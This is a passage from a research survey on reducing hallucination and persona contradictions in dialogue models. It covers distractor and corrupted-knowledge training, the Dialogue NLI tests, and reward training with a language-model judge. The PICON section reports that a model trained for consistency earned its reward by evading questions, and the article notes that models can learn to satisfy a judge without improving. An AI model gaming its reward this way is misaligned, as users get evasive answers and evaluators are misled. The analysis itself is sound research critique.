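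ACK-DEF reduced hallucination by a third overall and by about three-quarters on antonym passages, but made no clear difference on unaltered passages. The percentages are consistent with 100 samples per test set and three judgments per sample. If so, the rise from 13% to 14% is a difference of three judgments out of 300. At that sample size, the fall on antonym passages is too large to be due to chance, but the two synonym results could be.

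The paper shows one example under all four conditions. A user remarks that some dogs look amazing, and the unaltered passage says that golden retrievers are well suited to suburban or country environments. Both models repeat this, although the model with the original training first claims to love golden retrievers. Light synonym replacement turns "or country" into "operating elbow room land", evidently because the software took "or" for the abbreviation of "operating room". The original model copies some of the nonsense, describing the dogs as suited to "suburban operating elbow", while the ACK-DEF model leaves it out.

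Heavier replacement produces a passage that begins "gild retriever make up considerably suit", which the original model repeats nearly word for word. The ACK-DEF model's reply opens with "Not very clear, maybe they are!", followed by a statement that the dogs can be found in suburban areas and a request that the user point out any mistake. The antonym passage describes the dogs as "unequal disadvantageously suited" to suburban areas. In response, the original model generates a claim to own a retriever that is "unequally suited" to the suburbs, while the ACK-DEF model generates "That sounds pretty good."

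The last reply counts as an improvement because it makes no false claim about dogs. However, it expresses no doubt and hardly fits the user's remark. A user would take it as agreement and would not learn that anything was wrong with the system's source. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some stock replies do not fit the conversation, and suggest having a large language model rewrite them.

### How far the ACK-DEF result goes

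Sun and colleagues describe hallucination as persisting with inappropriate knowledge and producing replies inconsistent with the facts. By that description, a reply that repeats a false passage is a hallucination, even though it is the only correct kind of reply under a strict standard of faithfulness. The fall from 21.67% to 5.67% therefore shows that the model repeated fewer falsehoods, not that it followed its supplied knowledge more closely. The rates on unaltered passages also suggest a lenient standard. PLATO's rate was 13%, whereas judges in the FaithDial project found hallucinated content in 48% of T5's replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations.

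The overall figure of 15.33% averages four equally weighted test sets, three of them corrupted. Few real systems would receive that much corrupted text. If 10% of passages were corrupted, split equally among the three kinds of corruption, the hallucination rates estimated from the ratings would be 14.3% with the original training and 14.2% with ACK-DEF, a difference too small to notice.

A larger problem is that the corruptions in the test match those in training. The same software garbled both sets of passages, and the stock evasions serve as the reference replies for the antonym test. This inflates the automatic scores. BLEU-1, which measures how many of a reply's words also occur in the reference reply, rose from 0.30 to 0.42 on familiar topics with antonym passages. The model could achieve this gain by learning nineteen phrases. Its replies also became less varied. Distinct word pairs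 made up 48% of all word pairs in the original model's replies and only 20% in the ACK-DEF model's.

Sun and colleagues didn't test well-formed sentences with the wrong date, which a model couldn't recognize by their grammar. Nor did they test intact passages on the wrong subject, although they give irrelevant search results as one reason for the work. They expect other ways of altering knowledge to help as well, but they tried only synonyms and antonyms, on one dataset and with one model. They also didn't train on each of the three kinds of example separately, so it is unclear which caused the improvement.

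Garbled text is easy to detect, which may explain why ACK-DEF did so little harm on unaltered passages. The model may still have become less likely to use them. Knowledge F1 fell from 0.4736 to 0.4535 on unseen topics, but only from 0.4546 to 0.4520 on familiar ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that when a topic is unfamiliar, the model may treat true knowledge as unreliable and not use it fully. They regard this as a possible safeguard against hallucination, but it would be a serious drawback in a system meant to tell people things they don't know.

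The score's two components, recall and precision, cast some doubt on that explanation. Recall is the share of the passage's words that appear in the reply, and precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the passage.

| Unaltered passages | Recall | Precision | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics, original training | 0.361 | 0.701 | 13.7 |
| Familiar topics, ACK-DEF | 0.370 | 0.654 | 16.2 |
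| Unseen topics, original training | 0.373 | 0.744 | 12.4 |
| Unseen topics, ACK-DEF | 0.366 | 0.688 | 13.1 |

Recall on unfamiliar topics fell by less than 0.01, which suggests the model wasn't holding back on them. Most of the change is in precision, which fell by similar amounts on familiar and unfamiliar topics. The ACK-DEF model used about as much of each passage as before but added more words of its own. Those words could be hedges, harmless conversation or unsupported statements. The paper doesn't report how often the model hedged when given unaltered passages, which would show whether it had begun to treat them as doubtful.

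### GLM-Dialog: learning which snippets are useful

ACK-DEF damages the gold sentence, whereas Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GLM-Dialog*, used intact but irrelevant text. GLM-Dialog is a Chinese dialogue model with 10 billion parameters that consults a search engine before every reply, even to a greeting. As a result, much of the text it retrieves is useless. In one example, a conversation about a science-fiction novel turns to the Hugo Award, and the system retrieves a text about Victor Hugo.

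Training had two stages. The first used millions of social-media exchanges to teach the model conversational Chinese. The second added knowledge, drawing on existing collections of dialogues and questions and on 800,000 conversations between users and an earlier chatbot. Those user conversations came with no background text, so the researchers ran software that matched names in them to Wikipedia entries and used the entries' descriptions as knowledge. They used descriptions from low-confidence matches as distractors, which is a good choice because these descriptions resemble real search errors.

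The second stage combined two losses. One is the ordinary loss on the human reply, given the conversation and all the snippets. The other trains a small classifier, attached to the language model, to label each snippet as useful or not:

−Σ [ lᵢ log cᵢ + (1 − lᵢ) log(1 − cᵢ) ]

Here lᵢ is 1 if snippet i is useful and 0 if it is a distractor, and cᵢ is the classifier's probability that the snippet is useful. If the classifier gives the Victor Hugo text a probability of 0.9, the loss on it is 2.3; at 0.1 the loss is 0.1. The formula printed in the paper omits the second term, so the classifier could minimize that loss by labeling every snippet useful. The two losses have equal weight. This is the selection design, one of the four for negative knowledge, with an added label. The label trains the model to judge relevance even when the conversation alone predicts the reply.

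To test the parts of the method, three annotators rated how five versions of the model replied to the same 100 conversations. Each version in the table adds one step to the one above it.

| Version | Hallucination score (lower is better) | Use of verifiable knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social-media training only | 0.293 | 0.447 |
| Adds dialogue and question collections with knowledge | 0.223 | 0.483 |
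| Adds knowledge to the 800,000 user conversations | 0.167 | 0.633 |
| Adds the classifier loss | 0.137 | 0.660 |
| Adds further data from GLM-Dialog's own conversations | 0.107 | 0.727 |

Hallucination fell at every step while the replies became more informative, so the model didn't improve by saying less. The classifier loss accounts for a small part of the gain, lowering the hallucination score from 0.167 to 0.137. That is a difference of about three replies in 100, which could be due to chance. The last step used the classifier to find good new training conversations, so the classifier may have contributed to that gain too. No version was trained on the same useful snippets without distractors, so the experiment can't show what the distractors contributed.

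Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which a separate classifier first decided whether a conversation needed knowledge. This version scored 0.217, twice the full model's score. They attribute the result to the classifier discarding knowledge that the conversation needed.

GLM-Dialog was more informative than other systems but not the most accurate. In everyday conversations with people, its hallucination score was 0.127, while PLATO-2, a model of similar size that used no search engine, scored 0.068. On factual subjects they were nearly equal, at 0.134 and 0.129. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GLM-Dialog, because a system that states fewer facts has fewer chances to get one wrong. Still, the gap is larger in everyday conversation, where search results are least likely to be relevant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that irrelevant results are still harming GLM-Dialog's replies.

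### Contrastive training with altered entities

Two other methods swap names or phrases and train the model to separate the altered version from the genuine one. *Improving the Robustness of Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue via Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) presents EnCo, a method for systems whose knowledge consists of triples such as (Nintendo, founded, 1889). EnCo creates five harmless and five harmful variants of each training example. A harmless variant rewords the conversation but keeps the names, and omits up to 15% of the triples.

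In a harmful variant, each name in the conversation has a 30% chance of being changed. The software swaps most of these names for others of the same type, such as one company for another, and swaps the rest for names of a different type or deletes them. It then makes the same change in the triples. If "Nintendo" becomes "Sega" in the question, the triple becomes (Sega, founded, 1889). The researchers did this so that the model couldn't detect the change from a mismatch between the question and the triples.

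The model learns to write the human reply from the original and the harmless variants. The added contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(h · h⁺) / ( exp(h · h⁺) + exp(h · h⁻) ) ],

where h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the model's internal representations of the original, a harmless variant and a harmful one. If h is equally similar to both variants, the loss is 0.69. If h · h⁺ is larger than h · h⁻ by 3, the loss is 0.05.

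In the paper's formula, these representations cover only the conversation, so the false triples have no direct effect on the loss. The harmful variants don't enter the ordinary loss either. EnCo trains the model to distinguish conversations about different things and to cope with missing knowledge, but not to recognize false knowledge.

Wang and colleagues tested EnCo on three Chinese datasets: KdConv, DuConv and DuRecDial. On DuConv, they also corrupted the test data and compared EnCo with the same model without its additions. BLEU-1 here is on a scale from 0 to 100.

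| Test data | Model without EnCo (BLEU-1) | Model with EnCo (BLEU-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.91 | 40.10 |
| 30% of the names in the knowledge deleted | 32.91 | 37.42 |
| 30% of the names in the knowledge replaced | 31.77 | 36.11 |

EnCo's BLEU score fell less than half as much as the comparison model's when names were missing, and a little over half as much when they were wrong. BLEU compares a reply with one that a person wrote using the original, correct knowledge. When the supplied knowledge is false, a higher score may mean that the model ignored it and guessed the right name from the conversation or from memory. Many users would welcome the right name, but the reply would be less faithful to the supplied knowledge. Wang and colleagues also asked five students to rate 200 sets of replies. The students preferred EnCo for fluency, coherence and informativeness, but did not rate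 hallucination. The results therefore show that EnCo's replies stay closer to the human ones, but do not show whether it hallucinates less.

MixCL, by Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, has better evidence on errors but addresses a different task. The model receives no supplied knowledge when it replies. It has to remember what it learned from Wikipedia in training, so the method can reduce false statements but can't show faithfulness to a text. In a pilot study, three experts found false statements in 24% of 200 replies by BART and irrelevant material in another 27%. (The paper calls these "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations, a third meaning for the two terms.)

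MixCL gets its negative knowledge from two sources. A search program finds Wikipedia passages that match the conversation but aren't the gold sentence. The model also writes knowledge sentences, and an NLI classifier helps select those that the gold knowledge doesn't support. The second source is valuable because it captures errors the model tends to make.

The program then swaps a phrase from a negative sentence into the gold one. In the paper's example, a true statement that the footballer Thierry Henry was born and raised in Paris receives the phrase "Montreal, Quebec, Canada" instead. Such a sentence is fluent and plausible, unlike most of ACK-DEF's antonym sentences. The loss raises the probability of the genuine words and lowers that of the swapped ones:

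−Σ [ φⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − φⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ) ]

Here pⱼ is the probability the model gives to word j after the words before it, and φⱼ is 1 for genuine words and 0 for swapped ones. If the model gives the swapped word "Montreal" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss, but at a probability of 0.05 it adds only 0.05. Genuine words that follow a swapped phrase still count as genuine, so the model gets some practice in returning to the facts after an error, which ordinary training on human text doesn't provide. Two other losses continue the usual training on human replies and on Wikipedia text, with the Wikipedia text included to preserve the model's existing knowledge.

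Annotators used Google to check the facts in 100 replies on familiar topics and 100 on unseen ones. On familiar topics, 89% of MixCL's replies were factually correct, compared with 76% of BART's. On unseen topics, MixCL scored 87% and BART 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. A version of BART that was given retrieved passages scored 89% on familiar topics and 91% on unseen ones, so retrieval still seemed to work at least as well on unseen topics as relying on knowledge stored in the model.

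The researchers also removed parts of the method, but measured the effect only by overlap scores. On familiar topics, knowledge F1 was 0.223 for the full method, 0.191 without the loss on mixed sentences, and 0.208 with random negatives instead of carefully chosen ones. About half of the benefit therefore seems to depend on using negatives that confuse the model. On unseen topics, dropping the continued training on Wikipedia lowered scores slightly more than dropping the loss on mixed sentences. Some of the improvement in factual accuracy may therefore have come from memorizing more facts rather than from learning to avoid particular errors.

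### Choosing a fact among distractors

In most of these experiments, researchers have to use a judge or a score to infer from the reply which knowledge the model used. *Question Generation in Knowledge-Driven Dialog* (Faille, Brabant and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that quizzes a user about a subject, using a set of Wikidata triples as its knowledge. Before each question, the model writes out the triple it will base the question on, so a program can check whether that triple is relevant, irrelevant or invented.

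The conversations come from KGConv, a dataset of about 70,000 dialogues. One is about Sitara Achakzai and has relevant triples for her field of work, birthplace and manner of death. The researchers added up to three distractors of each of three types, but never more distractors in total than relevant triples. The first type describes another subject of the same category, in this case another person. The second uses a relation that occurs in the dialogue, such as someone else's birthplace. The third is an unrelated fact from elsewhere in the dataset.

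They fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, with the ordinary loss on the correct triple followed by the question. This is a simple form of the selection design, with no contrastive term or separate classifier. When the model was given the earlier questions, answers and triples, 97% of the triples it generated were relevant, across more than 300,000 test cases. It chose a distractor with a familiar relation about 2% of the time and other types of distractor almost never. Increasing the number of distractors made little difference.

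The conversation history affected the results more than the distractors did. When the input included the earlier questions without their answers, the share of relevant triples fell to 89%, mainly because the model repeated facts already used in the dialogue. In all conditions, about 2% of the triples were not in the dataset, so the model sometimes invented a fact even with a list of suitable ones in its input.

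These are good results for such a small model, but the task is easier than most conversation. Many distractors concern a person or place that the dialogue never mentions, so a model can often reject them just by matching names. All the models trained on a mixture of inputs with and without distractors, so the results don't show how well a model would do without such training. A quiz question such as "Where was she born?" also contains almost no information about the person, so the model has few opportunities to add unsupported facts after choosing the right triple.

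## Persona contradictions and distractor personas on PersonaChat

Research on PersonaChat has focused on contradictions of the persona rather than on unsupported additions, which speakers can hardly avoid. The experiments with Wikipedia knowledge used distractors in training, whereas the main method that uses distractor personas on PersonaChat introduces them when the dialogue model generates a response and doesn't change its training.

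### Dialogue NLI and its 31 candidate replies

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) introduced Dialogue NLI, the main resource for studying persona contradictions. It has about 343,000 pairs of sentences from PersonaChat, each labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Annotators reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). Software then attached these triples to utterances with matching or similar wording.

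Rules assign the labels based on the triples. Two sentences with the same triple entail each other. Two sentences contradict each other if one speaker likes cooking and the other dislikes it, if one is short and the other tall, or if one has three sisters and the other four. When people checked the 16,500 test pairs, a majority agreed with the rule's label for 12,376 (75%). The same rules produced the training labels, so many of those are probably wrong too.

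The dataset also counts two statements as contradictory if one person is unlikely to say both. For example, "I'm a lawyer" contradicts "I'm a doctor" under this definition, although a few people could truthfully say both.

Welleck and colleagues built a test from these labels. Each example gives the model a persona, the conversation so far and 31 candidate replies. One is the reply the human speaker gave, ten share its triple, ten have a contradicting triple, and ten are random utterances. The model ranks the candidates, and Contradict@1 is the share of examples in which it ranks a contradictory reply first.

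The best ranking model from the original PersonaChat study put a contradictory reply first in 32.5% of examples about what the speaker has, 17.6% of those about likes and 8.0% of those about physical attributes. Welleck and colleagues then added a filter. A classifier trained on Dialogue NLI compares each candidate with each persona sentence, and the system lowers the candidate's score s if it finds a contradiction:

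new score = s − λ × (s₁ − sₖ) × c

Here s₁ and sₖ are the scores of the candidates ranked first and k-th, and c is the classifier's confidence in the contradiction, or 0 if it finds none. With λ = 1 and c = 1, the first candidate drops to k-th place. The filter lowered the three rates to 9.0%, 4.1% and 5.7%.

The classifier labeled 88.2% of the test pairs correctly. A classifier trained on sentences about image captions labeled only 46.4% correctly, so the filter depends on labels from this kind of conversation.

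### Generative models and contradictory words

Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, gave the test to three generative models that were then among the best on PersonaChat: ControlSeq2Seq, TransferTransfo and Blender. Each model ranked the candidate replies by perplexity. They put a contradictory reply first in 46.3%, 46.5% and 42.4% of the 542 examples, respectively, and the true reply first in 7.9%, 11.1% and 18.8%.

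A random choice among the 31 candidates would be contradictory 32% of the time, so all three models did worse than chance. A fairer baseline is 48%, because the models mostly rejected the ten random utterances, and ten of the other 21 candidates are contradictory. When Blender chose one of those 21, it chose a contradictory one 48% of the time, the same as chance, and the other two models did so about 55% of the time. The models could separate on-topic replies from random ones, but the persona did not help them reject contradictory ones.

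Kim and colleagues then compared the perplexity of individual words in true and contradictory replies. In one example, where the persona describes a blonde girl with short hair, "blonde" in the true reply had a perplexity of 461.6 (a probability of about 0.2%), while "brown" in a contradictory reply had 17.3 (about 6%). On average, perplexity was 106.7 for the contradictory words and 280.1 for their counterparts in the true replies. They conclude that the models behave more like plain language models than like models that use a persona.

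These averages overstate the problem, so the ranking results are better evidence. The contradictory words came only from replies that a model had ranked first, and a model ranks a reply first because its words are probable. Even a model that is usually consistent with the persona should therefore have low perplexities in this sample.

The contradictory replies also shared slightly more words with the persona than the true replies did, though they were further from it in meaning. The models may therefore have relied on matching words, as the early ranking models did.

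### An imagined listener

Kim and colleagues address persona contradictions by simulating a listener that tries to guess the model's persona. The listener chooses among the given persona and two distractor personas taken from other conversations. At each step, the method favours words that would help the listener guess correctly.

Let S₀(w | i) be the probability that the unmodified model gives to the next word w under persona i, given the conversation and the reply so far. Let p(i) be the listener's current belief that the speaker has persona i. After hearing w, the listener's belief in persona i is

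L(i | w) = S₀(w | i)^β × p(i) / Σⱼ [ S₀(w | j)^β × p(j) ],

where the sum runs over the given persona and the distractors. The new probability of w is proportional to

L(i | w)^α × S₀(w | i),

with i now standing for the given persona. The number β sets how much the latest word affects the listener, and α sets how much the listener affects the choice of word. Once the program has chosen a word, the listener's belief after that word becomes p(i) for the next step.

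Suppose the given persona has blonde hair, the only distractor has brown hair, and the reply so far is "My hair is". For simplicity, assume that the model chooses between two words, that α = β = 1, and that the listener initially assigns equal probability to both personas.

| Step | "blonde" | "brown" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the given persona | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability under the distractor | 0.1 | 0.9 |
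| Listener's belief in the given persona after this word | 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4 |
| Belief × probability under the given persona | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| New probability | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The unmodified model assigns a higher probability to "brown" than to "blonde", even though "brown" contradicts the persona. The listener reverses this order because "brown" is much more likely under the distractor. With α = 2, the probability of "blonde" rises further, to 0.73.

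The method can only amplify a difference that the model already makes between personas. If the distractor were about owning two dogs, the model might give "blonde" a probability of 0.4 and "brown" 0.6 under both personas. The listener's belief would then stay at 0.5 for either word, and the method would leave the probabilities unchanged. A useful distractor has to differ from the given persona on the point the reply is about.

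Random distractors often fail to do this, so Kim and colleagues also trained a separate program to select them. For each training conversation, they recorded which distractor persona best helped the model rank the true reply above other consistent replies and contradictory ones. The program stores these choices and looks up distractors that worked in similar conversations. This way of choosing distractors seems to require candidate replies already known to be consistent or contradictory, although the paper presents the imagined listener as needing no consistency labels.

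Both versions change only the probabilities the dialogue model samples from, without retraining it. The table gives Contradict@1 for each version and for the classifier-based filter.

| Contradictory reply ranked first (%) | ControlSeq2Seq | TransferTransfo | Blender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.3 | 46.5 | 42.4 |
| Listener with random distractors | 34.0 | 29.7 | 30.6 |
| Listener with learned distractors | 24.5 | 19.7 | 19.6 |
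| NLI filter alone | 8.1 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| NLI filter and listener with learned distractors | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

Learned distractors roughly doubled the benefit for Blender, but the NLI filter alone did much better. That comparison favours the filter, because its classifier was trained on labels made by the same rules that determine which test candidates are contradictory. Part of its advantage may come from fitting those rules, including their mistakes. The two methods were closer at picking the true reply, which TransferTransfo ranked first in 18.8% of examples with learned distractors and 17.2% with the filter.

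The gains in ordinary conversation were smaller. Three judges rated each of 250 replies as consistent with the persona (1), neutral (0) or contradictory (−1). TransferTransfo's average rose from 0.53 to 0.61, while its engagingness hardly changed. That rise is equivalent to four in every 100 replies changing from contradictory to consistent, or eight changing from neutral to consistent. The candidate test always includes ten contradictory replies, which probably makes contradictions look more common than they are in ordinary conversation.

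Too much weight on the listener also causes errors. One persona liked cats and enjoyed building houses. At α = 8, the model generated the claim that it builds houses for its cats, which neither persona sentence supports. At α = 10, it produced strings of persona words with hardly any grammar.

### Training on contradictory replies

The alternative is to change the model itself. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, took consistent and contradictory pairs from Dialogue NLI. They used the ordinary loss on the consistent replies and the following loss on each contradictory reply y, where x is the text it contradicts:

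−Σ log(1 − p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁))

The penalty here applies to the whole reply, whereas MixCL later applied it only to swapped words. If the persona has no pets, penalizing "I have a cat" lowers the probability of "I" and "have" as well as "cat". The ordinary loss then has to restore the probability of the harmless words.

Li and colleagues report that the method makes models more consistent. They also used the same loss to reduce copying, a common fault on Wizard of Wikipedia. The share of a reply's word sequences that also occurred in its input fell from 0.441 to 0.229, compared with 0.160 in human replies. Word overlap with the human reply also fell slightly, from 0.368 to 0.346. Penalizing unwanted output can therefore change a model's replies considerably, though copied passages are much easier to detect than contradictions. According to *MoCoRP* (2025), a later system called BoB applied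 unlikelihood training with inference data from outside dialogue, which avoids labelling conversations.

Unlikelihood training depends on a collection of contradictory replies, which may differ from the contradictions the model tends to produce. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) instead used reinforcement learning. The model generates its own replies, an NLI classifier scores them against the persona, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. This targets the model's actual errors, but the model may learn to score well with the classifier without becoming more consistent. Later work with language models as judges shows that this is a real risk.

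### Removing the irrelevant persona sentences

A reply usually draws on one persona sentence at most, so the rest of the persona is distractor knowledge that every PersonaChat model already sees in training. Cao, Bi and colleagues (2022) thought this made the data too hard to learn from. In *A Model-Agnostic Data Manipulation Method for Persona-based Dialogue Generation*, they used an NLI classifier to find the persona sentence that matched each reply, then deleted the other persona sentences and all but the last utterance of the conversation history.

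The 65,719 original examples yielded 26,693 simplified ones, so at most 41% of the human replies matched any persona sentence. The researchers added a similar number of new examples with edited personas and matching replies. They trained the model first on the simplified material and then on the original conversations, so it learned to use a persona sentence before it had to find one among distractors.

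| Replies by | Automatic consistency score | Judged consistent with a persona sentence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.472 | 53.1% |
| Transformer, original training | 0.235 | 30.4% |
| Transformer, simplified examples first | 0.485 | 51.3% |
| GPT-2, original training | 0.518 | 50.8% |
| GPT-2, simplified examples first | 0.557 | 54.8% |

The gain was large for a Transformer trained from scratch and small for GPT-2, which was pretrained on a large amount of general text. Another experiment isolated the effect of deleting the irrelevant material. Without the edited personas, the Transformer scored 0.454. Its score fell to 0.352 when the researchers put the deleted sentences and utterances back into the same examples.

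Distractors are still necessary later in training. Compared with the full method, a Transformer trained only on the simplified examples had a higher consistency score (0.637) but also a higher perplexity on the ordinary test conversations (104.8 versus 37.3). The order of training also mattered, since training on the original conversations first and the simplified examples last gave a consistency score of 0.912 but much worse replies by the other measures.

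These results also show that the automatic score can easily mislead. A classifier compares the reply with each persona sentence, and the score adds 1 for each sentence it judges the reply to support and subtracts 1 for each it judges the reply to contradict. A reply that supports one sentence and contradicts another therefore gets 0, the same as a neutral reply such as "Sounds good". A model that keeps reciting its persona scores far higher than people do, because people often talk about other things. The human ratings in the table have a similar weakness, because they record whether a reply matched at least one persona sentence, not how often it contradicted one.

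### Corrupted replies with a quality score

Saggar, Darling and colleagues (2025), in *Score Before You Speak*, trained on corrupted replies without a separate penalty. They removed the nouns in human replies one at a time and had a language model fill each gap without seeing the persona or the conversation. The new reply might contradict the persona, go off topic or rephrase the original. A program then scored its similarity to the original, which had a score of 1.0.

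The score goes into the input during training, so the model learns what replies look like at each level of quality. In use, the score in the input is always 1.0. K2R, the two-stage Wikipedia system, uses confidence scores in a similar way, but they describe the supplied knowledge rather than the reply.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on PersonaChat and on ConvAI2, an extended version of the dataset.

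| Training data | Consistency score (%), PersonaChat | Consistency score (%), ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 57.9 | 64.1 |
| Original and corrupted replies, no quality score | 43.2 | 51.1 |
| Original and corrupted replies, with the quality score | 64.5 | 73.1 |

Training on corrupted replies lowered consistency on PersonaChat by about 15 points when nothing distinguished them from genuine replies, but raised it by nearly 7 points when they were marked as undesirable. The smaller model, DialoGPT, had clearly learned to use the mark. Its consistency on PersonaChat was 66.6% when the input specified a score of 1.0 and 54.2% when it specified 0.95.

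Four people also rated replies to 100 test inputs on a scale from 1 (contradicts the persona) to 3 (reflects it). The average rose from 2.58 to 2.86, and the replies also fitted the conversation better. This is better evidence than the automatic score, but some of the rise could come from mentioning the persona more often. The quality score is also only a rough guide to contradiction, because changing "cat" to "dog" can make a sentence contradict the persona while leaving it very similar to the original.

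### Reinforcement learning with a language model as judge

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, revived the idea of rewarding consistency, with a large language model as the judge. Their aim was to make programs that stand in for people, such as simulated patients and students. In each conversation, the judge decides whether each of the T utterances fits the persona, and the score is the share that do:

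consistency = (1/T) × Σ J(persona, utterance),

where J is 1 for a consistent utterance and 0 for an inconsistent one. The researchers used these verdicts to train Llama-3.1-8B on conversations of up to 60 turns.

In open-ended conversation, training raised the score by 58.5%, which would take it from 0.619 to about 0.98. The score also rose by 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients, and it stayed high in long conversations. However, Mistral-7B scored 0.955 in open-ended conversation without this training, so much of the gain there came from fixing a weakness of one model.

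The reward and the main test used the same score, so it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects consistency or skill at scoring well with the judge. Human ratings were not a firm standard either, since pairs of raters agreed 71% of the time on open-ended conversation, with a kappa of only 0.21. According to the paper, the reward may also penalise a speaker who changes their mind for a good reason, which a convincing simulated patient would sometimes do.

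### Chained questions and a human baseline

*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested the resulting model and seven other kinds of persona agent by questioning them at length. A language model first asks ten questions about basic facts such as age, occupation and family. It then asks 40 more, each building on earlier answers. For example, an agent that claims to be a professor may have to give the code of a course it taught last term. Finally, the language model repeats the first ten questions. The researchers also gave the same test to 63 people, who answered as themselves.

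The test calculates internal consistency from two shares. The non-contradiction rate n is the share of answers that do not conflict with earlier ones, and cooperativeness c is the share that actually address the question:

internal consistency = 2 × c × n / (c + n)

An agent that evades every question never contradicts itself, but its c and its score are both 0. The table shows the human result and five of the eight groups, each averaged over ten personas.

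| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Nemotron Personas (prompted) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Character.ai (commercial service) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DeepPersona (prompted) | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Abdulhai and colleagues' model (reinforcement learning) | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter (fine-tuned) | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

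The model trained for consistency rarely contradicted itself, but it failed to address four out of five questions, often by giving an irrelevant answer. When training rewards only the absence of contradiction, a model can earn the reward without answering the question. The study did not test the same model before reinforcement learning, so the result does not prove that this training caused these failures. The result also does not show that prompting is generally better than fine-tuning, because the prompted agents all ran on Gemini-3-Flash, a more capable model than the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

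Five of the eight groups had a higher non-contradiction rate than people. Evasive answers inflate this rate because they count as non-contradictory. But even if all of the Nemotron agents' contradictions fell within their cooperative answers, only about 4% of those answers would be contradictory, compared with about 7% for people. The best prompted agents therefore no longer contradict themselves more than people do, though they still fall short of people in answering the questions.

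Whether that gap is a fault depends on whether the agent should be faithful to its persona or convincing as a person. If a persona does not contain a course code, the strictly faithful reply is to admit not knowing it, which *PICON* counts as evasion. Inventing a code is more convincing but less faithful. A simulated research participant has to invent some details, but these should at least stay the same and be possible, unlike the unregistered web address that one agent gave for a tour company.

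The test also does not use the supplied persona, so an agent that ignored its persona and consistently played someone else would get full marks. Repeating the basic questions in a new conversation is a better indication of whether an agent relies on its persona, because one that does should give the same answers. DeepPersona gave the same answers 92% of the time, Character.ai 55%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning 31%.

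### Personas that defy expectations

Most PersonaChat personas are easy to believe. A model that predicts that a dog owner likes walks will usually be right, so the dataset seldom tests whether a model follows a persona that conflicts with its default predictions. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, compared PersonaChat with personas based on American opinion surveys, including people whose views are unusual for their background, such as a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal. The model has to predict each person's answers to survey questions from their backstory.

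Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted 27% to 29% of the answers correctly from the backstory alone. The paper's own method, QuirkyMind, raised this to 38% to 41%. It contrastively trains a compact representation of the persona to be close to the person's true answers and far from the wrong options. An ordinary fine-tuning method averaged about 28% on these surveys with Llama 3.1. On 800 similar questions based on PersonaChat, ordinary fine-tuning was right 99.9% of the time and QuirkyMind 97.6%.

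The low survey scores do not mean that models contradict the text 60% of the time, because a wrong guess about an unstated opinion is unsupported but does not contradict the persona. For example, a backstory about climate activism does not imply opposition to phasing out coal, and most readers would guess that the person supports it. A test of faithfulness would have to state the unusual opinion in the persona and check whether the model keeps to it.

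A related problem arises with well-known fictional characters, because the model has learned more about them in training than the supplied profile contains. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked a model playing Anakin from *Star Wars* about his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek*, and it answered as if the friendship were real. Checking each statement against the script and what the model had learned in training raised the share of supported statements on such trick questions from 61% to 72% with GPT-3.5. PersonaChat can't test for this problem, because its characters were made up for the dataset and the model has no memory of them.

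### Whether PersonaChat can still measure the gap

PersonaChat was hard enough in 2020 to show that strong models ignored their personas, but it is now a poor way to compare good models. Models with ordinary fine-tuning almost always choose the answer that fits the persona. For written replies, the usual consistency score has no meaningful maximum, and by 2022 GPT-2 already scored higher than the human replies. Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023) surveyed work up to 2022 in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* and found no precise and established measure of consistency. Later studies still use different measures.

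The test with 31 candidates measures contradiction more directly, but the 2025 and 2026 studies of persona training did not use it. It also covers only contradictions between two sentences. In one PICON interrogation, an agent named its spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the year of the marriage. The contradiction only appears when all three answers are combined. PersonaChat conversations average about 15 utterances across both speakers, which leaves little room for such errors to build up.

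PersonaChat would still be useful for the narrower purpose of testing whether a training method reduces contradictions or only makes the model talk about itself more, if people marked contradictions in freely written replies separately from neutral remarks and mentions of the persona. The long interrogations and the unusual personas are better suited to finding where current models still fail.

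## Training large language models with distractor passages

Much of the later research on distractor training concerns large language models that answer single questions from retrieved documents. This task is simpler than dialogue because each question has a known answer, but the models are closer to those in current chatbots.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds the passages that best match the question, often five to twenty, and the system puts them all into the prompt.

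### Why search programs return irrelevant passages

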